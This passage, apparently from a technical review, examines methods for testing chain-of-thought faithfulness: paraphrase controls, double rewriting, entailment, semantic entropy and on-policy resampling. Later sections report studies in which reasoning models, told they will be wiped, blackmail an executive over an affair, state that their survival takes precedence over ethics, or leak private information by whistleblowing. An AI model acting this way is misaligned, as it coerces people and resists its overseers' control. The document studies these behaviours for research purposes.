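I find the second reading, that doubt is content, more convincing for most of the sentences that the classifier counted. Someone monitoring a model would want to know that its reasoning flags a possible error, and wouldn't regard that as style. Some expressions, such as a stray "hmm", may be mannerisms. On either reading, the rewritten chain is a poor control for wording, because it differs from the original in something that may well affect the answer. The readings have different implications for faithfulness. If doubt is content, the models are using what they wrote, much as a reader would expect, but if it is style, the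 answers depend on features of the text that a reader would ignore.

It is also unclear whether the missing doubt caused the mistakes. The rewriter replaced the model's informal voice with textbook prose, which could have lowered accuracy on its own. Adding "Wait" after the paraphrase raised the average score on logic problems by at most three points, but this is weak evidence either way because one word is a poor substitute for all the doubts that the paraphrase removed. A better experiment would compare a paraphrase that keeps every doubt with the original chain with only the doubts removed. If accuracy fell only for the chain without doubts, that would be good evidence that doubt matters.

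Probes of the models' internal activations could distinguish paraphrased from untouched chains with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, but this doesn't show which of the differences affected the answer. A large internal change also needn't mean that the content changed. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites with the same meaning sometimes altered a model's internal representations more than edits that changed the meaning.

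### Rewriting twice

If a rewriter always leaves traces of its own style in a text, one remedy is to compare texts that both have those traces. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *RATE* for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They wanted to measure how much an attribute of a response, such as positive sentiment, affects its score.

The obvious method is to have a language model rewrite the response without the attribute and compare the two scores. But their rewriter, GPT-4o, also corrected typos without being asked. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewritten versions. Let R be the reward and Re(y, w) a rewrite of text y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

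R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

They tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across many reviews, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more typos to the reviews that started with vowels, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

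For the tempting step, the rewriter would change the total from 20 to 19 and then back to 20, and the experimenter would compare rollouts from the 19 version and the restored 20 version. This should match unintended changes better than an ordinary paraphrase does, because both versions come from the same kind of instruction. The original step is still useful as a check. If it and the restored version lead to different answers, the rewriter has changed something else that matters.

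Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effects must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it.

For reasoning steps, the direction of the rewrite could easily matter. A rewriter asked to make "The number has 20 bits" less certain might add that a leading zero could reduce the count. If asked to make the sentence certain again, it would probably delete both the doubt and this hint. Only one of the two sentences would then contain the hint, so its effect would not cancel. A rewriter's habits can also build up with each pass. If it always shortens a text by a fifth, a 100-word passage has 80 words after one rewrite and 64 after two.

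Side changes can distort the estimate even when they are the same in both texts, because they can alter the effect of the edit being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's reasoning is full of doubt, and a false total lowers accuracy by only 5 points because the model usually catches the mistake. In assertive reasoning, the same false total lowers accuracy by 30 points. A rewriter that removes the doubt from both versions would give an estimate of 30 points, which is correct for the rewritten reasoning but six times the effect in the reasoning the model wrote.

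## Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

An experimenter who paraphrases a step, or who resamples one and discards the repeats, has to decide when two sentences mean the same thing. Entailment is a stricter test than a cosine cutoff, which uses a general measure of similarity. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts share a meaning if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary. "The number has 20 bits" entails "The number has more than ten bits", but the second doesn't entail the first, since the number could have 15 bits.

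Natural language inference is the task of judging such pairs. A classifier labels each pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, where neutral means that the first text leaves open whether the second is true. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used one such classifier, DeBERTa, to group a language model's answers by meaning. They attached the question to both answers, because a short answer may mean little without it. "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

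### Sorting samples into groups

The procedure starts with several answers that the model has given to the same question. It then works through them in order:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions.
3. If the classifier finds entailment both ways, add the answer to that group.
4. If no group matches, start a new group with this answer.
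5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers are left.

Using one representative per group reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if the answers end up in three groups, the procedure compares at most 24 pairs. The shortcut is valid if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that an answer that matches the representative also matches the rest of the group.

Real classifiers are not perfectly transitive, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, because they sometimes accept pairs that are only nearly equivalent. Suppose a lenient classifier matches the step "The number has about 20 bits" with both "The number has 20 bits" and "The number has 19 or 20 bits", but does not match those two with each other. If "about 20 bits" comes first, it becomes the representative and all three steps end up in one group. If "20 bits" comes first, "19 or 20 bits" gets its own group. Kuhn and colleagues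 report that this rarely matters for their data, where most matches are clear-cut.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, a 2026 paper on search-assisted reasoning, removes the dependence on order by linking every matching pair and treating each connected set of answers as a group. But this always groups the three steps above together, including the two that the classifier labeled different. A long enough chain of near-matches could group "20 bits" with a step that has a very different meaning.

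### Semantic entropy

Once the answers are in groups, their entropy measures how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. Let p(c) be the probability that the model gives an answer in group c. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues estimate p(c) by adding the probabilities that the model assigns to the sampled answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples. If ten resampled steps fall into groups of six, three and one, it gives

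−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

The entropy would be zero if all ten steps had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded versions of one claim would also score 2.30.

Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples is usually too low, because the samples miss some of the rarer meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares this to counting the species in a forest after a short visit. A standard correction from ecology, which the paper tests and improves on, raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats when the ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one.

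Semantic entropy was originally meant to detect answers that a model has probably made up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be confabulating.

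The usual score for such a warning is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random uncertainty scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping. Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because those produce low entropy.

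A good score may also mostly reflect how difficult the questions are. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that on made-up arithmetic problems, a rule that counted digits and operations predicted a small model's mistakes about as well as semantic entropy did. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy did much better than the difficulty measure, with an AUROC of 0.87.

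### Comparing a pair and measuring a spread

Entailment and semantic entropy often appear together, but they describe different parts of a replacement experiment. Entailment is a relation between two particular steps, such as the original and its replacement. Semantic entropy measures how varied the model's possible next steps are after a given prefix, so it isn't a property of any one replacement.

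Suppose that of the ten resampled steps, six restate the total of 20, three plan a conversion to decimal, and one gives a total of 19. The entropy is 0.90 nats whichever step the experimenter uses as the replacement, but only the last changes the total from 20 to 19. High entropy also doesn't show that the step matters, because all ten steps might lead to the same final answer. It can usefully indicate whether resampling is likely to produce many alternatives.

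The entropy of next steps is hard to interpret, even as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues found this with biographies written by GPT-4. A resampled sentence might describe the person's family instead of their profession, so the variation reflected the order of the facts and not doubt about any of them. They solved this by breaking each biography into separate claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and measuring the entropy of new answers to those questions. In the bits problem, a model that is certain that the total is 20 might still either state it or check it, which would produce high entropy. To measure uncertainty about the total, the experimenter should ask the model for the total.

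Some work on reasoning uses "semantic entropy" for other quantities. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) computes a "pairwise semantic entropy" for each pair of statements in a chain to measure how coherent the chain is. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines a semantic entropy over the last few steps, which falls when a model starts to repeat itself. Neither quantity measures the alternatives at a single point or could establish that a replacement is clean.

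### Correct deductions all follow from the problem

Two-way entailment is at least the right kind of test for a pair of steps, but it has a serious flaw that shows up in mathematical reasoning. Let Q be the problem and A and B two steps. With Q as context, A entails B if Q and A together imply B. If B is a correct deduction from Q, then Q alone implies it, so A entails B whatever A is. Any two correct deductions from Q therefore entail each other.

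In the bits problem, "The number has 19 bits" and "Its decimal value is 419,430" both follow from the problem, so the test treats them as equivalent. But they play different roles in a chain of thought, since the first gives the answer and the model still has to work it out from the second.

Wrong steps also entail each other. "The number has 20 bits" contradicts the problem, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including "The number has 21 bits". That second step also contradicts the problem, so it implies the first. Under strict logic, the test would only separate right claims about this number from wrong ones.

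Actual classifiers don't reason so strictly. DeBERTa probably can't convert a base-16 number, so it would likely label the two correct steps neutral, which happens to give the better result. A modern reasoning model could derive both steps and might well accept them as equivalent. The verdict therefore depends on how much mathematics the judge can do and how it interprets the instruction.

Researchers who compare formal statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, face the same difficulty, because any two proven theorems imply each other. *SemantEq* (2026) proves each statement while assuming the other. When an automatic search finds a proof, the checker in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) also confirms that the proof uses the other statement, since it could otherwise accept unrelated statements. *ProofBridge* (2025) limits how complex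 the proof may be, which should also exclude pairs that are equivalent only after substantial work.

Similar requirements would help with reasoning steps. A short argument can use the decimal value 419,430 to show that the number has 19 bits. But 262,144 different numbers have 19 bits, so no argument from the number of bits alone can lead back to 419,430. The pair therefore correctly fails the test.

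Leaving out the problem is simpler, but steps in a chain of thought are full of pronouns and symbols, and nobody can tell whether "So it's 20" means the same as "That gives 4n" without knowing what "it", "that" and n stand for. Supplying the whole prefix would show what they stand for, but the prefix includes the problem. One compromise is to rewrite both steps as self-contained sentences and compare those without the problem. The rewritten sentences never enter the model's chain of thought, so their style can't affect the rollouts.

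For factual questions, it matters less whether the classifier is given the question. McCabe and colleagues leave it out when they group answers, and their classifier still agrees well with a human annotator. But they ask the models for complete sentences, which need less context than most reasoning steps do.

### What a failed test leaves open

Two-way entailment between self-contained sentences detects some changes that embeddings tend to miss. Changing a number or adding "not" produces a contradiction, even if the wording is nearly the same. The table compares the four example replacements with "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits" and gives the verdicts a careful reader would probably reach without solving the problem.

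| | Original entails replacement | Replacement entails original | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewording** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Changed number** | No, they conflict | No, they conflict | No |
| **Doubt** | Yes, it is a weaker claim | No | No |
| **Decimal plan** | No, it only states a plan | No | No |

Three of the replacements fail, each for a different reason, and the final column doesn't distinguish them. A failed test shows that something differs, but not that exactly one thing does. The separate results for the two directions are more informative than the final column. One-way entailment suggests that the replacement is weaker or stronger than the original, and a contradiction suggests that it makes a rival claim. But a contradiction doesn't show whether the replacement gives a new total or only denies the old one.

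Many steps also make no claim that could be true or false. Some are plans, such as "Let me convert the number to decimal first", and others are questions, such as "Is it really four bits for every digit?" A classifier will still assign labels to these steps, but it is unclear what the labels mean.

Passing the test doesn't establish isolation either, because two steps can entail each other and still differ in length, style or role. Similarly, the paraphrases used by von Recum and colleagues preserved the logic but no longer expressed the doubt.

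### Agreement with human judgement

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. Their classifier matched the labels in 92.7 per cent of cases for trivia questions and 95.3 per cent for questions about a given passage. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and accuracy fell to 61 per cent in a sample of 100.

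McCabe and colleagues used questions with several possible correct answers, such as naming a continent. They compared each method's groups with a human annotator's by measuring how often the two agreed on whether a pair of answers belonged together. A newer version of DeBERTa agreed with the annotator on 85 per cent of pairs when the answers had several meanings and 89 per cent when they all had the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84 and 80 per cent respectively, and grouping by embeddings reached up to 82 and 80 per cent at the best settings.

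These are good results for short factual answers, but they may not carry over to reasoning steps, which depend more on context and often contain several claims. Even at 85 per cent agreement, about 7 of the 45 pairs among ten samples would be misjudged. Some of these errors may do little harm to a measure of overall spread, but one error is enough to spoil an experiment that depends on a single replacement.

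Differences in the level of detail can also separate answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, and some answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The grouping separated them and produced high entropy, though the difference was probably irrelevant to the question. For the biographies they used a more lenient rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. This rule works well for short facts, but it would match the tempting step with the version that adds a doubt about leading zeros.

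### Factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the test should be whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, not whether they entail each other. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" give the same fact, but the second contains more detail. On 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, an entailment classifier gave an average similarity of only 0.29. An ordinary sentence encoder had the opposite problem and gave 0.91 to pairs that differed in the key fact.

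The low score is compatible with the good agreement that McCabe and colleagues found, because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs of very unequal length. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) reports similar failures when two answers describe the same process in a different order. Its solution is to average cosine similarities, which would bring back the problems with negation and numbers.

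Hoche and colleagues instead train an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. They sample many answers to each question, have a language model mark them as right or wrong, and train the encoder to place right answers close together and wrong ones further away. Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73, and improved results for 120 of 126 combinations of method, model and dataset. This is strong evidence that the way answers are compared limits how well these methods detect errors.

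But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "What is a correct next step in this problem?", where 19 bits and 419,430 are both acceptable. Training on correctness would teach an encoder to place these two steps close together even though they mean different things, which is the same flaw that entailment has.

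The underlying idea is still useful if the experimenter asks a narrower question. "According to this step, how many bits does the number have?" has one correct reply for each step, so the experimenter can compare the replies instead of the full sentences. Pishehvar and colleagues do something similar when they extract short final answers from mathematical solutions before grouping them. In a replacement experiment, the narrow question in effect names the target, and comparing the replies tests whether the target changed but not what else changed.

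### Graded measures

Sorting steps into groups also discards information about how close two groups are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, note that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their alternative puts the similarities between all the answers into a matrix, scales it so that the diagonal entries add up to one, and computes

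KLE = −Σ λ × ln λ

where the sum runs over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. These play the role that group probabilities play in ordinary semantic entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, the result is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as for two separate groups. If s = 1, it is zero. At s = 0.8 the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is 0.33 nats. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

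Grading seems to help detect errors. In the comparison by Hoche and colleagues, before they changed the encoder, the average AUROC was 0.68 for kernel language entropy and 0.61 for semantic entropy. Grading also avoids an all-or-nothing decision about whether "20 bits" and "about 20 bits" belong together. But a small difference in meaning can decide the answer, and a graded score would tend to give it little weight.

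Other variants change the grouping or the formula. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distances between their embeddings rather than by entailment, but the result again depends on what the encoder captures. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, replace the usual entropy with −ln Σ p(c)², which gives more weight to the largest groups. For groups of six, three and one, this comes to 0.78 nats instead of 0.90. They also adjust for uncertainty in the model's probabilities. All of these variants measure spread, so an experimenter could not use even a perfect one to determine whether a particular replacement is clean.

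### Asking about one difference at a time

A language model can compare two steps directly, without the three labels of natural language inference. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025), which describes a way to make reasoning models faster, includes a prompt that instructs a model to compare the steps' main ideas, logical structure and numerical results. The model should reply "aligned" or "unaligned", and choose "unaligned" if the comparison is too hard.

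This prompt suits reasoning steps better than a general entailment classifier does because it mentions calculations. But in a replacement experiment, it still combines several comparisons into one verdict, as cosine similarity does.

An experimenter could instead ask about one named difference at a time. For the bits problem, the questions might be:

- What total does each step state, if any?
- Does either step express more doubt than the other?
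- Does either step mention a method or fact that the other leaves out?
- Does each step calculate, plan or question something?

The first question checks the target, and the others check for side changes. For a change from 20 to 19, a good replacement would change the answer to the first question and leave the other answers the same. The answers also show which side change to fix. If the new step adds a hint about leading zeros, the experimenter can remove the hint and ask the questions again.

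The judge can still be wrong. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are biased and unreliable as judges, and criticises methods that rely on them to verify reasoning steps. A judge's answers to narrow questions are easier to validate, since an experimenter can write pairs of steps with known differences and count how often the judge finds them. But errors accumulate across questions. A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time on each of four questions, with independent errors, gets all four right for only 81 per cent of replacements. The judge also can't report differences that the questions don't cover.

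## Replacements sampled from the model itself

A replacement can have the right content and still be a sentence the model would never write at that point. This can violate the fifth criterion, unchanged processing, because the model may respond to the sentence's oddity instead of building on its content. One remedy is to let the model write the replacement.

Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it after the same prefix, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions. Here it is the model's probabilities for the next token. Sentences written by a person or another model count as off-policy. So do sentences the same model wrote in a different chain of thought, because they followed a different prefix.

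"Plausibly" has no fixed threshold, so in practice researchers classify a sentence by its source. But the model receives only text, so if a person types a sentence that the model could have sampled, the probabilities of everything that follows are the same as if the model had written it. The source can therefore matter only through the sentence's words and how well they fit the prefix. One of the handwritten sentences in *Thought Branches* is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which a reasoning model might well write unprompted.

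### Why resampling resembles a randomised experiment

In a drug trial, random assignment prevents systematic differences between the treated and untreated patients. Resampling also rules out chance differences before the step, because all the rollouts share the same prefix. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that prefix alone, and chance decides which step comes next. The random draws that produce the step are independent of the later draws, which satisfies Woodward's fourth condition. They affect the answer only through the sentence they produce, so the third condition also holds, provided the target is the whole sentence.

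Sampling replacements from the model works only if the prefix is fixed. When Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, it rejected the applicant 99 per cent of the time when it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no". But the sentence had very little causal effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision. Whether a model expresses doubt also depends heavily on the prefix. *VERS* (2026), which tests a way of steering reasoning models, sampled new text at two points in each of 200 correct chains. The next paragraph began with doubt 8.8 per cent of the time at ordinary points, and 96.5 per cent of the time just before a paragraph in which the model had originally written "Wait". Anyone who compared doubtful and confident steps across different prefixes would mostly be comparing situations that call for doubt with situations that don't.

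A sceptic might ask whether a fresh run really shows what would have happened in the original one. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that it does. Let x be the original text, y what the model wrote after it, and x\* the changed text. The probability that the model would have written y\* is

P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

The original continuation y does not appear on the right-hand side, because the continuation sampled after one text gives no information about what would have been sampled after another. Other researchers prefer to reuse the original run's random numbers, which biases the new continuation towards the old one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, but not for explaining an output by finding small changes that would have altered it. The choice makes little difference to most replacement experiments, because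 both methods give the same distribution of answers when averaged over many original runs. They differ only in what they imply would have happened in a particular run.

The experimenter can still spoil the randomisation by selecting on the outcome, for example by sampling 100 new steps with one rollout each and picking a step whose rollout ended in an interesting way. Choosing the new step by its content and then sampling fresh rollouts from it is safer.

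### What chance does not separate

When a replacement sentence is sampled from the model, its tone, role and length vary at random along with its meaning. If an experimenter then keeps only the sentences that express doubt, these will differ from the rest in any other features that usually accompany doubt.

Here is an invented example from the bits problem. Of the doubts that the model samples in place of the tempting step, 80 per cent mention a leading zero. After a doubt with this hint, 80 per cent of rollouts end in 19. After a doubt without it, the share is 55 per cent, and after a plain restatement it is 50 per cent. For doubts as a group, the share is

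0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 55 = 75 per cent

Sampled doubts therefore raise the share by 25 points, but doubt without the hint raises it by only 5. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the 25-point rise is a natural effect and the 5-point rise is closer to an isolated effect.

Even controlled generation can change more than intended. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* generates texts by strengthening one feature inside a language model, and warns that this "is rarely 'surgical'" because correlated features tend to change too.

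### The experiments in *Thought Branches*

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of replacement in a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues devised in 2025. An AI assistant called Alex learns from a company's emails that an executive, Kyle, will have Alex wiped at five o'clock, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama-based model called Nemotron Ultra, and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence. Another language model judged whether each final response was blackmail. They also used a second scenario, in which a model might expose private information by whistleblowing.

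They then tried to deter this behaviour by inserting sentences of six kinds: alternatives, consequences, doubt, ethics, pauses and questions. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled a batch of candidates at the chosen position and used embeddings to keep those with the intended meaning.

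Most of the off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort the causal influence of reasoning.

The insertions were made at the five positions in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance. This gives resampling an advantage, because these are the positions where resampling changes the outcome most. But the pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions, so the choice of position can't explain all of the difference.

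They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Model's response | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail: no effect** | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| **Blackmail: acknowledged** | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
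| **Blackmail: plan shift** | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| **Whistleblowing: no effect** | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| **Whistleblowing: acknowledged** | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| **Whistleblowing: plan shift** | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But most of that difference is in acknowledgements. The rate of plan shifts was 67.4 per cent for resampled sentences, compared with 62.0 to 64.7 per cent for the others. Such a small increase seems unlikely to explain the much larger difference in final behaviour, unless the plans changed in different directions. The gap in plan shifts is wider in the whistleblowing scenario.

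It is also unclear how many of these shifts the insertions caused, because the comparison does not include untouched reasoning. In one published example, the inserted sentence is "What's the best way to approach this?", and the model continues with "Alternatively, perhaps there's a technical way", which it might have written without the insertion.

On mathematics problems, the pattern was reversed. The models ignored 32.3 per cent of resampled sentences but only 9.2 per cent of handwritten ones, and they changed their plans more often after handwritten sentences (64.7 against 55.1 per cent). But resampled sentences had the larger average effect (3.84 against 3.49) on a separate 0-to-5 scale based on how similar the text was before and after the insertion. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The results show at least that resampling's advantage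 in the decision scenarios does not necessarily carry over to problems like the one about bits.

### Does a larger effect mean a cleaner intervention?

A larger effect doesn't by itself show that an experiment is better. If a sentence's content makes no difference to the answer, a clean replacement will have no effect, while a replacement that also changes other things may have a large one.

The examples suggest that the sentences differed in content as well as origin. "But I'm not sure", taken from another model, could mean almost anything. "However, that's speculative", which the model sampled itself, rejects the previous sentence's idea that someone with Kyle's passcode could interfere with the wipe. The second sentence may have more influence because it is more specific. Sorting the candidates by embedding similarity would not reliably detect this difference.

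In a 2026 presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might ignore or overwrite an off-policy sentence: "not me" and "not relevant". The blackmail results are more consistent with "not relevant", because the models ignored their own sentences from other contexts slightly more often than handwritten ones, although their own sentences presumably had a more familiar style. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these were less effective than resampled ones. They infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. But since the model sees only the words, another explanation is that the agent's sentences said something different.

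*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence against "not me". The researchers gave two versions of a model, from different stages of training, both their own reasoning and each other's. Reasoning from the later version led to better answers, but the two versions responded to it similarly, with no detectable advantage from the text being their own. The versions are closely related, so the result may not extend to text by people or by unrelated models.

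Text from a different context can also have large effects. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" raised the frequency of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and added its first few sentences to the question with the hint removed. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

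*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports something similar for a model that writes out its reasoning before it controls a robot. When the instruction was correct, replacing the object's name in the reasoning with another object's lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was wrong, inserting reasoning that named the right object restored 47.8 points of the lost success. These edits changed a specific piece of information that the robot needed, while most of the sentences meant to deter blackmail in *Thought Branches* were vague. The near-zero results in that paper are therefore probably not a general property of off-policy text.

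A fairer comparison would match the sentences on meaning. Researchers could handwrite a version of "However, that's speculative" with the same target and about the same length, and see whether the gap remains. With an open-weight model, they could also calculate each sentence's probability given its prefix, instead of inferring it from the sentence's source.

### Content that comes back

The old content may soon return to the reasoning even after an on-policy replacement. If the experimenter removes the tempting step, the model may give the total of 20 anyway, two sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the removed sentence looks unimportant even if its content matters a great deal.

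Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a score they call resilience:

1. Cut the chain just before the target sentence and sample a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation whose embedding is closest to that of the target.
3. If the similarity is above a cutoff (they use the median), count one round, cut the text at that sentence and sample again.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

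The score is the number of rounds the content survives. Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest scores in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds.

The researchers then measured how much a sentence matters when its content is absent from the rest of the reasoning. Their measure, counterfactual++ importance, is

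importance++(S) = D[ P(A′ | T ≉ S for every later sentence T) ‖ P(A) ]

where P(A) is the distribution of answers after the original sentence S, as before. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only the first new sentence to differ from S, while this version requires the new sentence and every sentence after it to differ.

Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For two outcomes that start evenly split, this would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Two samples of 100 rollouts from an even split differ by 0.01 nats on average by chance alone, so these scores are hard to distinguish from no effect. Sentences that form a plan scored higher, although the ordinary measure had shown little difference between the categories.

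Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements rationalise a decision that the models reach in other ways. But they describe this as a null finding, not definitive evidence about whether the models act to preserve themselves. Their caution is justified, because removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in place, and a model could respond to that threat without writing that it wants to survive.

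### Selecting on later events

Counterfactual++ importance is defined using only the rollouts in which the removed content never returns. Whether it returns depends on what happens after the replacement, so these rollouts may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the removed sentence. The same problem is well known from medical trials.

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in the 1960s, is a famous example. Among men in the placebo group, those who took most of their tablets were more likely to be alive after five years than those who didn't. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) summarises an analysis in which the gap was 10.9 percentage points. The tablets contained no drug, so the gap probably arose because the men who kept taking them were healthier or more careful in other ways. Adjusting for such differences,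 including those that arose during the trial, reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

In a hypothetical version of the blackmail scenario, a self-preservation sentence has no effect on anything. After the experimenter replaces it, half of the rollouts become hostile and half cooperative, purely by chance. Hostile rollouts end in blackmail 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of them mention survival again. For cooperative rollouts, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. Within each group, mentioning survival is unrelated to blackmail.

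| Invented counts | Hostile | Cooperative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollouts** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **End in blackmail** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Never mention survival again** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Never mention it and end in blackmail** | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Half of all the rollouts end in blackmail, the same share as with the original sentence. But of the 50 rollouts that the measure keeps, only 13 (26 per cent) end in blackmail. The sentence would score 0.12 nats despite having no effect, because the selection removed most of the hostile rollouts.

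Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a general formula for such errors. Let A be 1 if a rollout has the outcome of interest and K be 1 if the researcher keeps it. The kept rollouts differ from the full set by

gap = Cov(A, K) / P(K = 1)

In the example, the covariance is 0.13 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.12, and dividing by 0.5 gives −0.24, or −24 percentage points. Pan and Pan developed the formula for researchers who test faithfulness only on problems the model originally answered correctly. They edited 1,000 arithmetic problems and checked whether GLM-5.3's answers changed as they should. Keeping only the problems the model had originally answered correctly raised its faithfulness score by 7.4 percentage points.

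Ordinary counterfactual importance avoids this particular error. It selects on the new step itself, which is the treatment, and keeps whatever follows.

The criticism does not weaken the finding about self-preservation much. If models mention survival mainly when they are about to blackmail, the selection would make these sentences look more important, not less. The selection also has little effect when the content rarely returns, since the researcher then discards few rollouts. The high scores for plans are more doubtful. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without writing a sentence that resembles a plan to send one, so keeping only the rollouts without such a sentence would remove most of the blackmail, however much the original plan contributed.

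The measure arguably answers a legitimate question about what the model would do if the content never appeared. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (Bulbulia, 2024) describes the same distinction in trials. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning people to a treatment, and the per-protocol effect is the effect the treatment would have if everyone followed it. Random assignment is enough to estimate the first but not the second. In the paper's example of a yoga trial, inflexible participants are less likely to keep up the practice and yoga changes flexibility, so researchers need special statistical methods to estimate the per-protocol effect.

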